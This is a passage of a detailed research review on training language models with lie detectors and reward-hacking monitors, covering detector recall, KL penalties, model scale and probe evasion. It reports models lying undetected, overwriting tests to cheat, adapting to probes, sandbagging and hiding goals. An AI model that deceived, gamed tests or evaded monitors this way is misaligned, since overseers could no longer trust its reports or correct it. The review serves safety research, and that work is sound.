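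Something else may also drive all three quantities. The researchers give the example of model size, which could affect the reference model, the reward model and the final policy at once. They checked that the pattern didn't come from assuming linear relationships. When they sorted runs into low, middle and high groups on one factor, the other was still associated with more deception within each group. This supports the claim that both factors matter, but measuring how much each contributes would require an experiment that changes the reference model while keeping the reward model fixed.

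### Resetting the reference model

Some training methods replace the reference model partway through. In one of these, called reference resets, the current policy periodically becomes the new reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines this method and notes that if every round of training reaches its best policy, round i produces the same policy as training with the original reference model and a penalty of β/i.

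For a lie detector, this would steadily undo the protection. Under the earlier assumptions (a reference model that lies in 5% of its answers, a perfect reward model, 68% recall and β = 0.5), the best policy lies in 11% of its answers after the first round, 48% after the second and 87% after the third. The penalty is just as strong in each round, but it keeps the policy close to a reference model that lies more each time.

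In the same paper, resets worked better than lowering β in ordinary preference learning, so developers have a reason to use them. If they do, Cundy and Gleave's advice to regularise towards a trusted, honest reference model would apply to every new reference model as well as the first.

### Fixing the divergence instead of β

Cundy and Gleave kept β constant, so the distance each policy moved from its reference model could vary. Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the distance instead, because they wanted to compare models of very different sizes and the same β lets some move further than others. An automatic controller raised β when the KL divergence went above 0.15 and lowered it when the divergence fell below, but kept β at or above 0.05. They chose 0.15 because it overlapped with the divergences in the 2025 study and to avoid policies that exploit flaws in the reward model.

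For one 8-billion-parameter model, the controller produced these penalties:

| Recall in training | Median β |
|---|---|
| 58.5% | 0.13 |
| 69.5% | 0.19 |
| 79.8% | 0.20 |
| 90.3% | 0.12 |
| 98.3% | 0.09 |

The penalty was strongest at 70–80% recall, close to the tipping point for the 2025 policies. By the formula, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the advantage of a missed lie from a factor of 22,000 to about 150. The stronger penalty could explain why deception fell more gradually as recall rose in the 2026 study, which lists the controller as one of the two most likely reasons.

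Their own check suggests that the controller did not flatten the curve. They repeated the Llama experiments with a fixed β, which should have made the curve steeper if the controller had been flattening it. The policies did move further from the reference model at low recall, as expected when undetected lies are common and well rewarded, but the rates of undetected deception were very close to those in the runs with the controller. Their other explanation, the shorter training of the reward model, seems more likely, and the more deceptive reference model may also have contributed.

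The check also shows that KL divergence is a poor guide to how honest a policy is, because it measures any change in the answers, including changes of style. For instance, many of the Llama policies learned to finish by asking whether the user wanted more information, which adds to the divergence without making an answer more or less truthful.

### Penalties in current practice

Cundy and Gleave doubt that penalties as strong as theirs are practical for the most advanced models, because developers use ever lower values of β to train reasoning models. Studies from 2026 mostly bear this out:

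- *DeepTool* (2026) trains a reasoning model to use tools with GRPO and sets β to zero.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, also has no penalty. Its developers couldn't fit both the policy and a reference model into the memory of their two graphics processors.
- *AGPO* (2026) compares values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 and keeps zero, which gave 77.2% accuracy on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 76.3% at 0.001.
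- *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts at 0.005 and reduces β to zero after 80 steps. This gave about 2% better accuracy than having no penalty at all.

Even a β of 0.005 is a twentieth of the default in the 2025 lie-detector experiments. The values aren't strictly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards and on how each program calculates the divergence. But the gap is large enough that the penalties in these studies would probably do little to keep a policy honest if undetected lies earned more reward than the truth.

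Developers of reasoning models have good reason to keep the KL penalty weak. They want the model to learn methods that its starting version rarely used, but the penalty discourages any answer that version was unlikely to give, including better proofs. A developer who raised β to 0.5 to discourage lying might lose much of the improvement in reasoning that training was meant to produce. Neither FAR.AI study measured this loss, since DolusChat doesn't score how helpful an answer is.

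Hollinsworth and colleagues defend their target divergence of 0.15 as realistic by pointing to Olmo 3, an openly released language model whose final reinforcement learning run ended at 0.075. They accept that very aggressive training runs may exceed 0.15. However, a small final divergence doesn't show that a penalty kept it small. A policy may stay near its reference model because moving away brought little extra reward, and it could still move much further if undetected lies earned high reward.

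Some recent work still uses stronger KL penalties. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1. This was also the default in the 2025 lie-detector experiments, where it kept policies honest only when the detector's recall was high.

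## Whether the threshold holds for larger models and other tasks

The tipping point of 60–75% recall comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one dataset. A level of recall that reliably produces honesty should also do so for models of other sizes and for other kinds of misbehaviour. Researchers tested both in 2026, using much larger models on the same dataset and a small model on tasks where it could cheat.

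### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained five Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen models, from 600 million to 32 billion. They set the detector's recall at five levels between 60% and 99%. In their summary of the study, they explain that larger models could have either helped or hindered training for honesty. Larger models' activations separate lies from truths more cleanly, which improves detectors. But larger reward models may learn more about which lies fool the cheap labellers, and larger policies may be better at exploiting what the reward model has learned.

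Comparing models at the same recall removes most of the benefit of a better detector. With recall fixed, a better detector only produces fewer false alarms, and false alarms don't affect the reward for lying in standard SOLiD. So there was some reason to expect the larger models to end up less honest.

Larger models ended up more honest. At 99% recall, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and 14% from the 405-billion-parameter policy. The trend was just as clear at 80% and 90% recall, and in the Llama models it remained clear when the researchers left out the largest model. The evidence is much weaker at lower recall. The Llama trend at the lowest settings was only marginally significant and depended on a single run of the largest model, and the Qwen models showed no significant trend at 60% or 70%.

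The two families also gave similar results at similar sizes. At 8 billion parameters, Llama was somewhat more honest than Qwen when recall was low, but the difference disappeared at high recall. The smaller models hardly differed.

A larger model still lied often when it was trained with a low-recall detector. In one variant, the researchers had each model write its own truthful and deceptive answers for the training data. The 70-billion-parameter policy trained this way with a detector at 60% recall lied in 78% of its answers, and an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a detector at 64% recall lied in 84%.

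Raising the detector's recall made every model more honest, but no setting in the study produced a model that always told the truth. Even when the detector caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, undetected lies made up about one in seven answers from the largest model and one in three from the smallest Llama model.

### How much of the remaining deception is real

The 14% figure depends on the threshold the researchers used to count undetected lies, which was 0.999 for every run, as in their tests of the reward models. A detector with 99% recall has a threshold well below that, so it would have caught some of the lies in the 14%. At the lowest recalls, the labelling threshold may have been above 0.999, so the count of undetected lies could be too low.

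A fixed threshold could also distort the comparison between model sizes. If a larger model's detector gives lies more extreme scores, the same threshold will catch more of them, and undetected deception will fall even if the policy lies just as often. This probably isn't the main reason for the trend, because detected lies were also rare at 90% recall and above, so counting all lies instead of only the undetected ones would barely change the result.

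The judge, GPT-4o, is a bigger source of uncertainty. Its verdicts matched a person's on 43 of 50 answers from the dataset (86%), but the sample is small, so the true figure could be between 76% and 94%. A 14% error rate matters far more when the measured rate of undetected lying is also 14% than when a policy lies in 80% of its answers.

Some evidence suggests that the judge overcounts lies when a model is mostly honest. The judge's 2025 and 2026 instructions produced different verdicts on 27 of 200 answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model before training. Under the newer instructions, the judge labelled 18 of the 27 deceptive, but the human annotator labelled only 9 deceptive. If the judge was right wherever the two versions agreed, the model's true deception rate was 25.5%, not the 30% measured with the newer instructions. But for the policy trained at 70% recall, the annotator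 mostly agreed with the judge's verdicts under the newer instructions. With the newer, stricter instructions, the judge therefore seems better at recognising evasive policies than honest ones.

Each evaluation also used only 200 questions, so the 14% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The researchers ran most of the basic settings three times but had the resources for only one run per setting at 405 billion parameters. The difference between 34% and 14% is too large for sampling error to explain, but the exact rate for the largest model is uncertain.

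Much of the difference between sizes also existed before training. As released, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, and the largest less than 20% of the time. Small models often make up details that aren't in the context, and the judge, following its instructions, would count many of these as deception. So the 34% for the smallest Llama model may include many plain mistakes. The largest model had little room to improve, and its 14% may consist mostly of deception that was already present before training. This fits the researchers' explanation that larger models benefit from more honest reference models.

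Those existing habits may be hard for the detector to catch. When the researchers collected lies from the models themselves, most came from prompting the models to deceive, but some appeared without any such instruction. The detector flagged only 9% of these uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one. Many were subtle, and several revealed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. If the trained policies' remaining lies are similar, 99% recall on the dataset's lies is weak evidence that the detector would catch them.

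### A model that could cheat on its tests

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that DolusChat is a somewhat contrived test, since a monitor that read the text could spot the lies more easily than a probe could. They also left out reasoning models and training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which makes up a growing share of model training.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied that kind of training in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. A flaw in the set-up let the model replace the real tests with its own, so it could earn full reward without solving the problem. The study's monitors looked for this cheating rather than for lying, but the incentives are much the same as in SOLiD, because undetected cheating earns more than an honest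 failure and detected cheating earns less than success.

Unlike SOLiD's detector, the monitor checks the policy's own answers at every step of reinforcement learning, and its verdict directly changes the reward for those answers. The policy therefore gets new information about the monitor throughout training. The KL penalty was also very weak, with β at 0.001, a hundredth of the default in the 2025 lie-detector experiments.

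The researchers' preliminary runs in December 2025 used three random seeds for most settings. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in fewer than one in a thousand answers. After training without a monitor, it cheated on about 79% of the test problems.

They then penalised answers that a monitor flagged, imitating an imperfect monitor by reversing some of the correct verdicts at random. With 90% of verdicts correct, the trained models cheated 15% of the time on average, but only one of the three runs failed. With a probe that was about 80% accurate during training, no cheating remained. Penalising answers flagged by an AI judge that was only about 50% accurate also gave some protection, although the model learned less about programming.

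By the end of most runs, cheating was either almost absent or had jumped to 40–60%, which resembles the sharp switch in the 2025 lie-detector study. Across all runs, the monitor's accuracy did not significantly predict how much the model cheated.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy is the share of all answers that a monitor classifies correctly, so both missed cheating and false alarms lower it. It can therefore be a misleading measure of how much cheating a monitor catches. The judge caught about 85–95% of the cheating, but its accuracy was low, mainly because it also flagged many honest answers.

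The probe's 80% accuracy is almost entirely a measure of false alarms, because there was so little cheating to catch. In the runs where the researchers penalised answers that the probe flagged, no more than three of the roughly 51,000 answers per run were successful cheating. The figure therefore means that the probe flagged about a fifth of the honest answers, and it gives no information about recall. The comparison with the 90%-accurate simulated monitor doesn't show that a worse detector of cheating worked better.

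These results are consistent with recall determining whether training produces honest models or undetected lying, but they can't establish it. With three seeds per setting, one more failed run would have changed the overall pattern considerably.

### When honesty can fail

The simulated monitor's failed run has a simple explanation in terms of expected reward. Code that ran earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and an answer flagged by the monitor lost 3. If the monitor caught 90% of the cheating, a cheating answer earned

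0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average. That is more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails. On problems the model couldn't solve, cheating was therefore the better strategy even at 90% recall.

The calculation extends to any monitor. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt passes the tests, r the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate. If the code always runs and the monitor's errors are random, cheating earns 3.5 − 3r on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − 3f. Honesty earns more when

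r − f > 1 − p

The left-hand side is Youden's index, which also determined the direction of training in the theory of noisy verifiers. If the model could solve every problem, p would be 1 and recall would only have to exceed the false-positive rate, but if it could solve none, the monitor would have to be perfect.

Wong and colleagues work through an example that agrees with this formula. They put the model's success rate at about 35% when cheating begins to spread. At that rate, with a 90%-accurate simulated monitor, an honest attempt earns a reward of about 1.25, compared with 0.8 for cheating. The two rewards would be equal at a success rate of 20%, which is how often the model solved the training problems at the start. The 90%-accurate monitor is therefore close to the borderline, so it isn't surprising that some runs failed and others succeeded.

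Task difficulty is a serious problem for the idea of a single recall threshold. In DolusChat, a truthful answer always earns its reward because the model only has to report what the context contains. In most practical tasks, an honest attempt can fail, and the recall needed for honesty to earn more reward than lying rises as the task gets harder. The same detector could therefore be good enough for easy problems but too weak for difficult ones.

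Difficulty did affect cheating in the later experiments. On the standard problems, every run without a monitor ended in cheating. On an easier set, where the model began by solving 49% of the problems, only 60% of such runs did, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. The formula can't explain this, since cheating always gets more reward when there is no monitor. A model that often succeeds honestly may take longer to discover that cheating gets more reward.

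### Random errors and real monitors

For the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the programming runs and used ten seeds for each setting. They also replaced the earlier probe, which they had trained on examples of this kind of cheating, with one trained on unrelated examples of deception. This is closer to what a developer would have before knowing how a model might cheat. The new results were much less encouraging, as most runs with either a probe or an AI judge ended in cheating.

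The last column below applies the formula to the error rates that the researchers measured before training:

| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Success rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| AI judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 59% |

Both simulated monitors prevented cheating at least as well as the judge and the probe did. The researchers attribute this to the simulated monitors' random errors, which leave no pattern for a model to learn. The comparison with the probe is not quite fair, because the simulated monitors also had higher recall. The comparison with the judge is a better test, because the judge had almost the same recall as the 70% simulated monitor and far fewer false alarms. If both monitors' errors had been random, the judge should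 have prevented more cheating.

The judge's errors were not random, and its accuracy fell by 43% during training in the runs the researchers examined. Three other judges not used in training also became 30–34% less accurate on the same answers. Cundy and Gleave's advice to keep a separate monitor out of training is still sensible, but this result suggests that a second monitor of the same kind may share the first one's weaknesses.

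All the judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. A developer choosing between them based on a fixed test would have had little reason to prefer the more capable ones.

### Changing the recall of one probe

Wong and colleagues also varied the programming probe's threshold, a test closer to the lie-detector experiments. The strictest setting caught 13% of cheating and flagged less than 1% of honest answers. The default caught 51% of cheating, and the most lenient caught 88% but flagged 40% of honest answers.

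Higher recall and heavier penalties both suppressed cheating more effectively. When the probe rarely flagged anything, the model learned to cheat without adapting to the probe, because the occasional penalties didn't outweigh the reward for cheating. The break-even calculation predicts this failure. With stronger monitoring, the main danger was that the model would adapt to the probe.

When the researchers doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, because avoiding the penalty now affected the reward more than solving the problem did. Raising recall by accepting more false alarms can therefore damage a model even when it prevents cheating.

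The researchers then tried two tasks that are closer to dishonesty. In one, the model answered patients' questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could increase its reward by making up details. For each task, they compared a basic probe with an improved version that had a lower threshold:

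| Task and probe | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Effect on the misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, basic | 18% | 10% | 62% | None |
| Medical, improved | 75% | 48% | 61% | Down 22 points, to the level without the flaw |
| Biography, basic | 62% | 27% | 69% | None |
| Biography, improved | 68% | 32% | 68% | Down 9 points |

The medical results are strong evidence against using accuracy as a guide, because the two probes had nearly the same accuracy but only the one with high recall worked. However, when the researchers switched to the improved probes, they also used easier questions and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. When they undid these changes one at a time, they found that each had contributed in the medical task.

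The biography results show why a recall figure from one task can't be applied to another. The improved biography probe had a recall of 68%, close to the medical probe's 75%, but it did little to prevent the model from inventing biographies. Once training was under way, the probe caught only about 30% of the invented biographies, less than half as many as a developer would have expected from the earlier figure.

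The biography task itself was not beyond monitoring. A more capable AI judge with a lower threshold reduced the misbehaviour by 86 percentage points.

### When the model stops treating cheating as deceptive

Recall can fall during training for more than one reason. Wong and colleagues describe the drop as learned evasion, in which the model adapts to the monitor because doing so earns reward. They found that their probes lost accuracy partly because training had changed the model's activations, so the probes gave the same text a lower score than they would have with the original model.

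A researcher who co-wrote related work on deception probes has proposed another explanation, that a model which repeatedly cheats gradually stops representing cheating as deceptive. A probe would then detect fewer signs of deception, even though the model has learned nothing about the probe.

To test this, the co-author gave models from the programming task a 20-question quiz on whether overriding the tests was acceptable, and measured how the probe's scores for cheating answers had changed. Some of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning. Others had only learned to imitate cheating answers, without a reward or a monitor.

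| Training | Change in probe score | Quiz answers endorsing the override |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Imitating answers from the probe-penalty runs | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Imitating cheating written by the original model | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

The most informative result is in the second row, where the probe's scores fell substantially in a model that had never trained against a probe, so evasion can't have been the cause. Imitation alone also reproduced all of the change seen in the probe-penalty runs. The probe may still have had an indirect effect, because its penalties influenced which cheating answers were left to imitate. The co-author noticed that those answers were more devious than those from runs without a probe, and suggests that this is why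 the change was larger.

This was a quick follow-up with a short quiz, and a difference of two or four answers could easily be chance. Some of Wong and colleagues' own results are also hard to explain entirely by the model changing its view of cheating through practice. In several runs, a probe kept the model from cheating, but the activations changed anyway. In one of these, the probe flagged about 60% of the answers at the start and almost none by the end, though all of them were honest. The model had never cheated, so practice can't have changed its view of cheating. The change seems to have been a harmless response to the probe's penalties, since it only removed false alarms.

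Probably both processes occur. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because reducing the pressure from a monitor would not stop a model's view of cheating from changing. In either case, a developer has to measure the detector's recall again after training, and the co-author agrees.

SOLiD's detector avoids both problems because it reads the activations of the original model. Even if the policy comes to represent a certain kind of lie as acceptable, a given text gets the same score as before. Recall on the policy's own lies can still fall, but only because the lies have changed.

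Other researchers have put deception probes into the reward during reinforcement learning. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, this has led to evasion in some cases and honesty in others, depending partly on the strength of the KL penalty and the weight given to the probe. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model would remove one source of evasion in that setting too, but it requires running a second model on every answer. Wong and colleagues consider probing the model being trained more realistic for large training runs.

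## Whether detectors can reach the recall that honesty needs

Any detector can reach 90% recall, the level that Cundy and Gleave recommend, if developers set its decision threshold low enough, but lowering the threshold also makes it flag more truthful answers. In standard SOLiD, each false alarm takes up an expert's time, and in SOLiD-Defer it penalises an honest answer. Developers also have to know that the recall is 90%, and that it holds for lies like those their model will tell.

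### The cost of expert review

Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the number of answers that experts have to check:

reviews = n/s + N × [s × r + (1 − s) × f]

Here N is the number of answers in the dataset, s is the share of them that are lies, and n is the number of lies in the detector's training data. As before, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Experts read 1/s answers on average for every lie they find, so they read about n/s answers to find the n lies for training. The rest of the formula is the number of flagged answers to review.

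In the main experiment, half of the answers are lies. With 120,000 answers, experts read 6,000 to find 3,000 training lies. At 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector then flags 48,000 lies and 600 honest answers, which experts also review. The total is 54,600 reviews, or nearly half the dataset.

If only a tenth of the answers are lies, the total falls to 40,680 reviews, but 30,000 of them go into finding lies to train the detector on. The detector then saves very little reviewing, because if experts instead checked 40,680 answers at random, a lie would earn 0.98 on average by the paper's formula (the paper prints 0.24), slightly less than a truthful answer. Cundy and Gleave conclude that a developer may do better with a less accurate detector that needs fewer training examples.

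The problem gets worse as lies get rarer. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, experts would have to read about 300,000 answers to find 300 lies. A developer would then probably train the detector on lies from another source.

### Detectors trained on other data

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by labeling DolusChat with detectors trained on two other datasets. These were MASK, which has 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts, which has 612 simple statements, half of them false.

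A detector trained on DolusChat itself has an easy job. At 90% recall, it flagged less than 3% of truthful answers for every model above 1 billion parameters. Larger models also make detection easier. Cundy and Gleave found that a randomly chosen lie outscored a randomly chosen truthful answer 98.1% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model and 99.5% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter one. (This measure is known as AUROC.)

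The borrowed detectors raised many more false alarms. The table gives the false-alarm rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues report at 90% recall. The last two columns give the cost formula's results for 120,000 answers, a tenth of them lies, excluding the cost of training the detector.

| Model | Detector's training data | Truthful answers flagged | Expert reviews | Share of flags that are lies |
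|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 11,100 | 97% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 12,900 | 84% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 14,800 | 73% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 25,900 | 42% |
| Qwen | MASK, best case | 43% | 57,200 | 19% |
| Qwen | MASK, worst case | 67% | 83,200 | 13% |

A borrowed detector is still practical for Llama, but for Qwen it requires more checking than using no detector. Without one, 40,000 random spot checks are enough to lower the average reward for lying to that for telling the truth.

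Policies trained with the borrowed detectors lied undetected about as often as those trained with the DolusChat detector, especially at 90% recall and above. This is expected in standard SOLiD, where experts correct the false alarms. But the researchers could measure recall on DolusChat because it records which answers are lies. A developer who borrowed a detector for lack of labelled lies could not tell which threshold gave 90% recall on the new task.

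A detector can also fail on the right task if the answers come from a different model. Commercial models wrote the answers in DolusChat. When Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced them with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the DolusChat detector, at high recall, flagged more than half of the truthful answers as lies. The researchers think the commercial models' answers are easier to classify because they are shorter and follow instructions better.

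The remedy is to train the detector on the model's own answers. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this kept false alarms about as low as in the original set-up at recall levels up to 90%. To get such answers, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check each one against the context and retried up to ten times. About 90% of the questions produced a usable pair. The check works because the context in DolusChat contains the truth. Checking would be much harder for lies about things the checker can't look up.

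### Letting the detector decide

SOLiD-Defer rejects every flagged answer. This saves 48,600 expert reviews in the example where half the answers are lies, but it means nobody corrects the false alarms.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much harm this does. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception rose again above 90% recall. But in the 2026 study, Defer did about as well as the full method in that range, and both gave roughly 10–20% undetected deception.

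Most of the 2026 comparison is a weak test of how false alarms affect the two methods, because there were so few of them. When the detector flags 0.3% of truthful answers, the two methods assign almost identical rewards. The informative runs used the MASK detector on an 8-billion-parameter model, where the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of all truthful answers at 99% recall. Even in those runs, Defer did no worse than the other method.

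The labels help explain why. If the detector flags both answers in a pair, they earn the same reward, so the preferred answer is chosen at random. At 99% recall and a 50% false-positive rate, this would happen in about half of the pairs if the detector's errors on the two answers were independent. In nearly all the others, the detector flags only the lie, and the truthful answer is preferred 88% of the time. The truthful answer would therefore be preferred in about 69% of all pairs, down from 87% in standard SOLiD but still a majority.

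This makes false alarms an unlikely cause of the rise in 2025, which came largely from one policy trained at 95% recall. The detector's false-positive rate at that setting was between 1% and 10%. If so few false alarms could undo the training, a rate of 50% should have done so more clearly. One unlucky run is a simpler explanation, but it isn't certain, because the 2025 reward model trained for twice as many passes and may have learned more from the false alarms about how the detector worked.

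Defer probably has a limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues are more cautious in their summary of the study than in the paper, warning that Defer's good results depend on a low false-positive rate. With the worst Qwen detector, which flags 67% of truthful answers at 90% recall, truthful answers would win only about 58% of comparisons, and average rewards would favour honesty only if recall were above 78%. Neither study measured how Defer affects the quality of honest answers. In ordinary training, rejecting half of them regardless of merit would discard much of the cheap labellers' information about which answers are helpful.

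### How precisely a test can measure recall

Cundy and Gleave chose their thresholds using 325 held-out pairs, which is too few to measure a very high recall precisely. If a detector misses 3 of 325 test lies, its measured recall is 99.1%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 97.3% to 99.8%. In a preference dataset of 58,500 pairs, that interval corresponds to roughly 100 to 1,600 missed lies. The difference could matter a great deal if policies stay honest because the reward model has not learned which lies the detector misses.

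The false-positive rate is equally uncertain. A threshold set for a 1% rate depends on about three of 325 truthful answers, so the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.7%. With 108,000 truthful answers, experts might have to review between about 200 and 2,900 false alarms.

Even if a detector caught all 325 lies, a developer could be 95% confident only that its recall was above about 99.1%. To show with the same confidence that recall was above 99.9%, the developer would need a test in which the detector caught every one of about 3,000 lies. If a tenth of answers were lies, experts would have to read about 30,000 answers to find that many.

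Cundy and Gleave could check their figures on the full preference dataset because DolusChat already contained the labels. A developer would have to pay experts for those labels, which is the expense the detector is meant to avoid. These intervals also account only for sampling error in the test lies. The trained policy may tell different kinds of lies than those in the test set, which can reduce recall by far more than two percentage points.

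### Detectors on more realistic lies

Early in 2025, detectors seemed to have reached the necessary recall. Cundy and Gleave cite a probe that detected 95–99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate, in tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly, which inflated that figure. The paper's method averages the probe's scores over each answer, but the code chose the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words), pooled across all answers. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2% at a 1% false-positive rate. In the DolusChat experiments, GRPO policies trained at about that recall were close to the tipping point.

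*Liars' Bench*, released in November 2025, tested existing detectors on a wider range of lies and found that they often did little better than guessing. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, according to a *Literature Review* of the paper. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes examples in which a model tries to convince the user that it is human, denies knowing the user's gender, or gives a wrong answer about biosecurity after the conversation has turned to making a weapon.

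Incorrect labels may explain some of those failures. An answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, and Cooney and colleagues found mislabelled examples among the weapons questions. They also tested a *Liars' Bench* model that was supposed to believe the user was male. On new tasks where gender mattered, such as translating into a language with gendered verbs, it assumed a male user only 49% of the time.

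In their own tests on 13 models trained to conceal something, published in June 2026, they kept only the answers in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives the gap between recall and the false-positive rate:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions | 0.50 | 0 points |
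| Older probe | 0.52 | 4 points |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.65 | 30 points |
| AI judge that reads the reasoning | 0.82 | 64 points |

The researchers set the thresholds of the two probes and the classifier to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers. If that rate carried over to these models' honest answers, the best probe caught about 31% of the lies, slightly below the break-even recall even for a policy that lies blindly.

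The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better, but it could read each model's reasoning as well as its answer, and the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. When set to catch 90% of the lies, it still flagged 26% of the honest answers. Using such a judge to label training data could also remove the evidence it relies on. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalising incriminating reasoning taught models to conceal their intentions.

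Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They are more hopeful about using detectors alongside other kinds of audit, where a moderate signal is still useful. Across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt instructed or pressured the models to lie. Nobody has yet tested whether this holds for lies that models learn in training.

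### Training on more kinds of lie

Probes may do badly on unfamiliar lies because they were trained on too few kinds. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) finds that different kinds of deception need different probes. On each of ten datasets, at least one specialised probe beat the standard one. But a developer would need to know which kind of lie to expect before choosing a probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained a single probe on the paper's more varied data, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

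A probe can rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies when it is used outside its training data. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI reports that all five linear probes it tested did this on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Under SOLiD-Defer, a detector with reversed results would train a model to lie.

The most encouraging results come from a much larger training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They also built larger probes that read six layers of the model and many tokens at once. They usually test an answer by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probe's scores for "yes" and "no".

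These probes did well at catching AI agents secretly carrying out a harmful side task. On one set of tasks, the probes scored a harmful step above a harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor of actions alone. The probes were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

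Even at a false-positive rate of 1% per step, an honest agent that took 50 steps would set off at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, if errors were independent. The researchers say that false positives may be a problem in practice. They also chose each threshold using the same steps on which they measured recall, so the results look somewhat better than a developer could expect on new data.

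They then tried the probes on models trained to deny a hidden goal, including seven of the kinds that Cooney and colleagues had trained. The median AUROC across eight models was 0.91, a large improvement on the median of 0.75 for the best probe in the earlier study, though the set of models differs slightly. But the model's probability of answering "yes" or "no" to the follow-up question did just as well, without any probe.

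The eighth model shows how much a single recall figure can conceal. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. They asked it about its goal in both settings:

| Customer | False denials flagged | Honest denials flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 94% | 2% |
| Free plan | 2% | 2% |

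When the model was talking to free customers, the probe did no better than chance at this threshold. The researchers suggest that the model has a separate persona for those customers, which may not "believe" that it has the goal, so its denial may not be a lie. Even if they are right, the probe wouldn't help an auditor who happened to question the model in that setting.

These results don't show that the new probes would keep a policy honest in SOLiD, because the researchers didn't train any model against them. The probes also target only statements the model believes to be false, not answers that mislead without saying anything untrue. Some of the answers that Cundy and Gleave's policies learned to give were evasive half-truths, and a probe with excellent recall on false statements might miss most of these.

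*Telling FIBS* also points out that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs. Its worst result came from a model trained to underperform at maths and deny it. The model's false denials scored higher than its honest ones only 63% of the time. Further tests suggested that the model didn't necessarily believe it had this goal when asked. When the conversation included an example of it underperforming, the figure rose to 93%.
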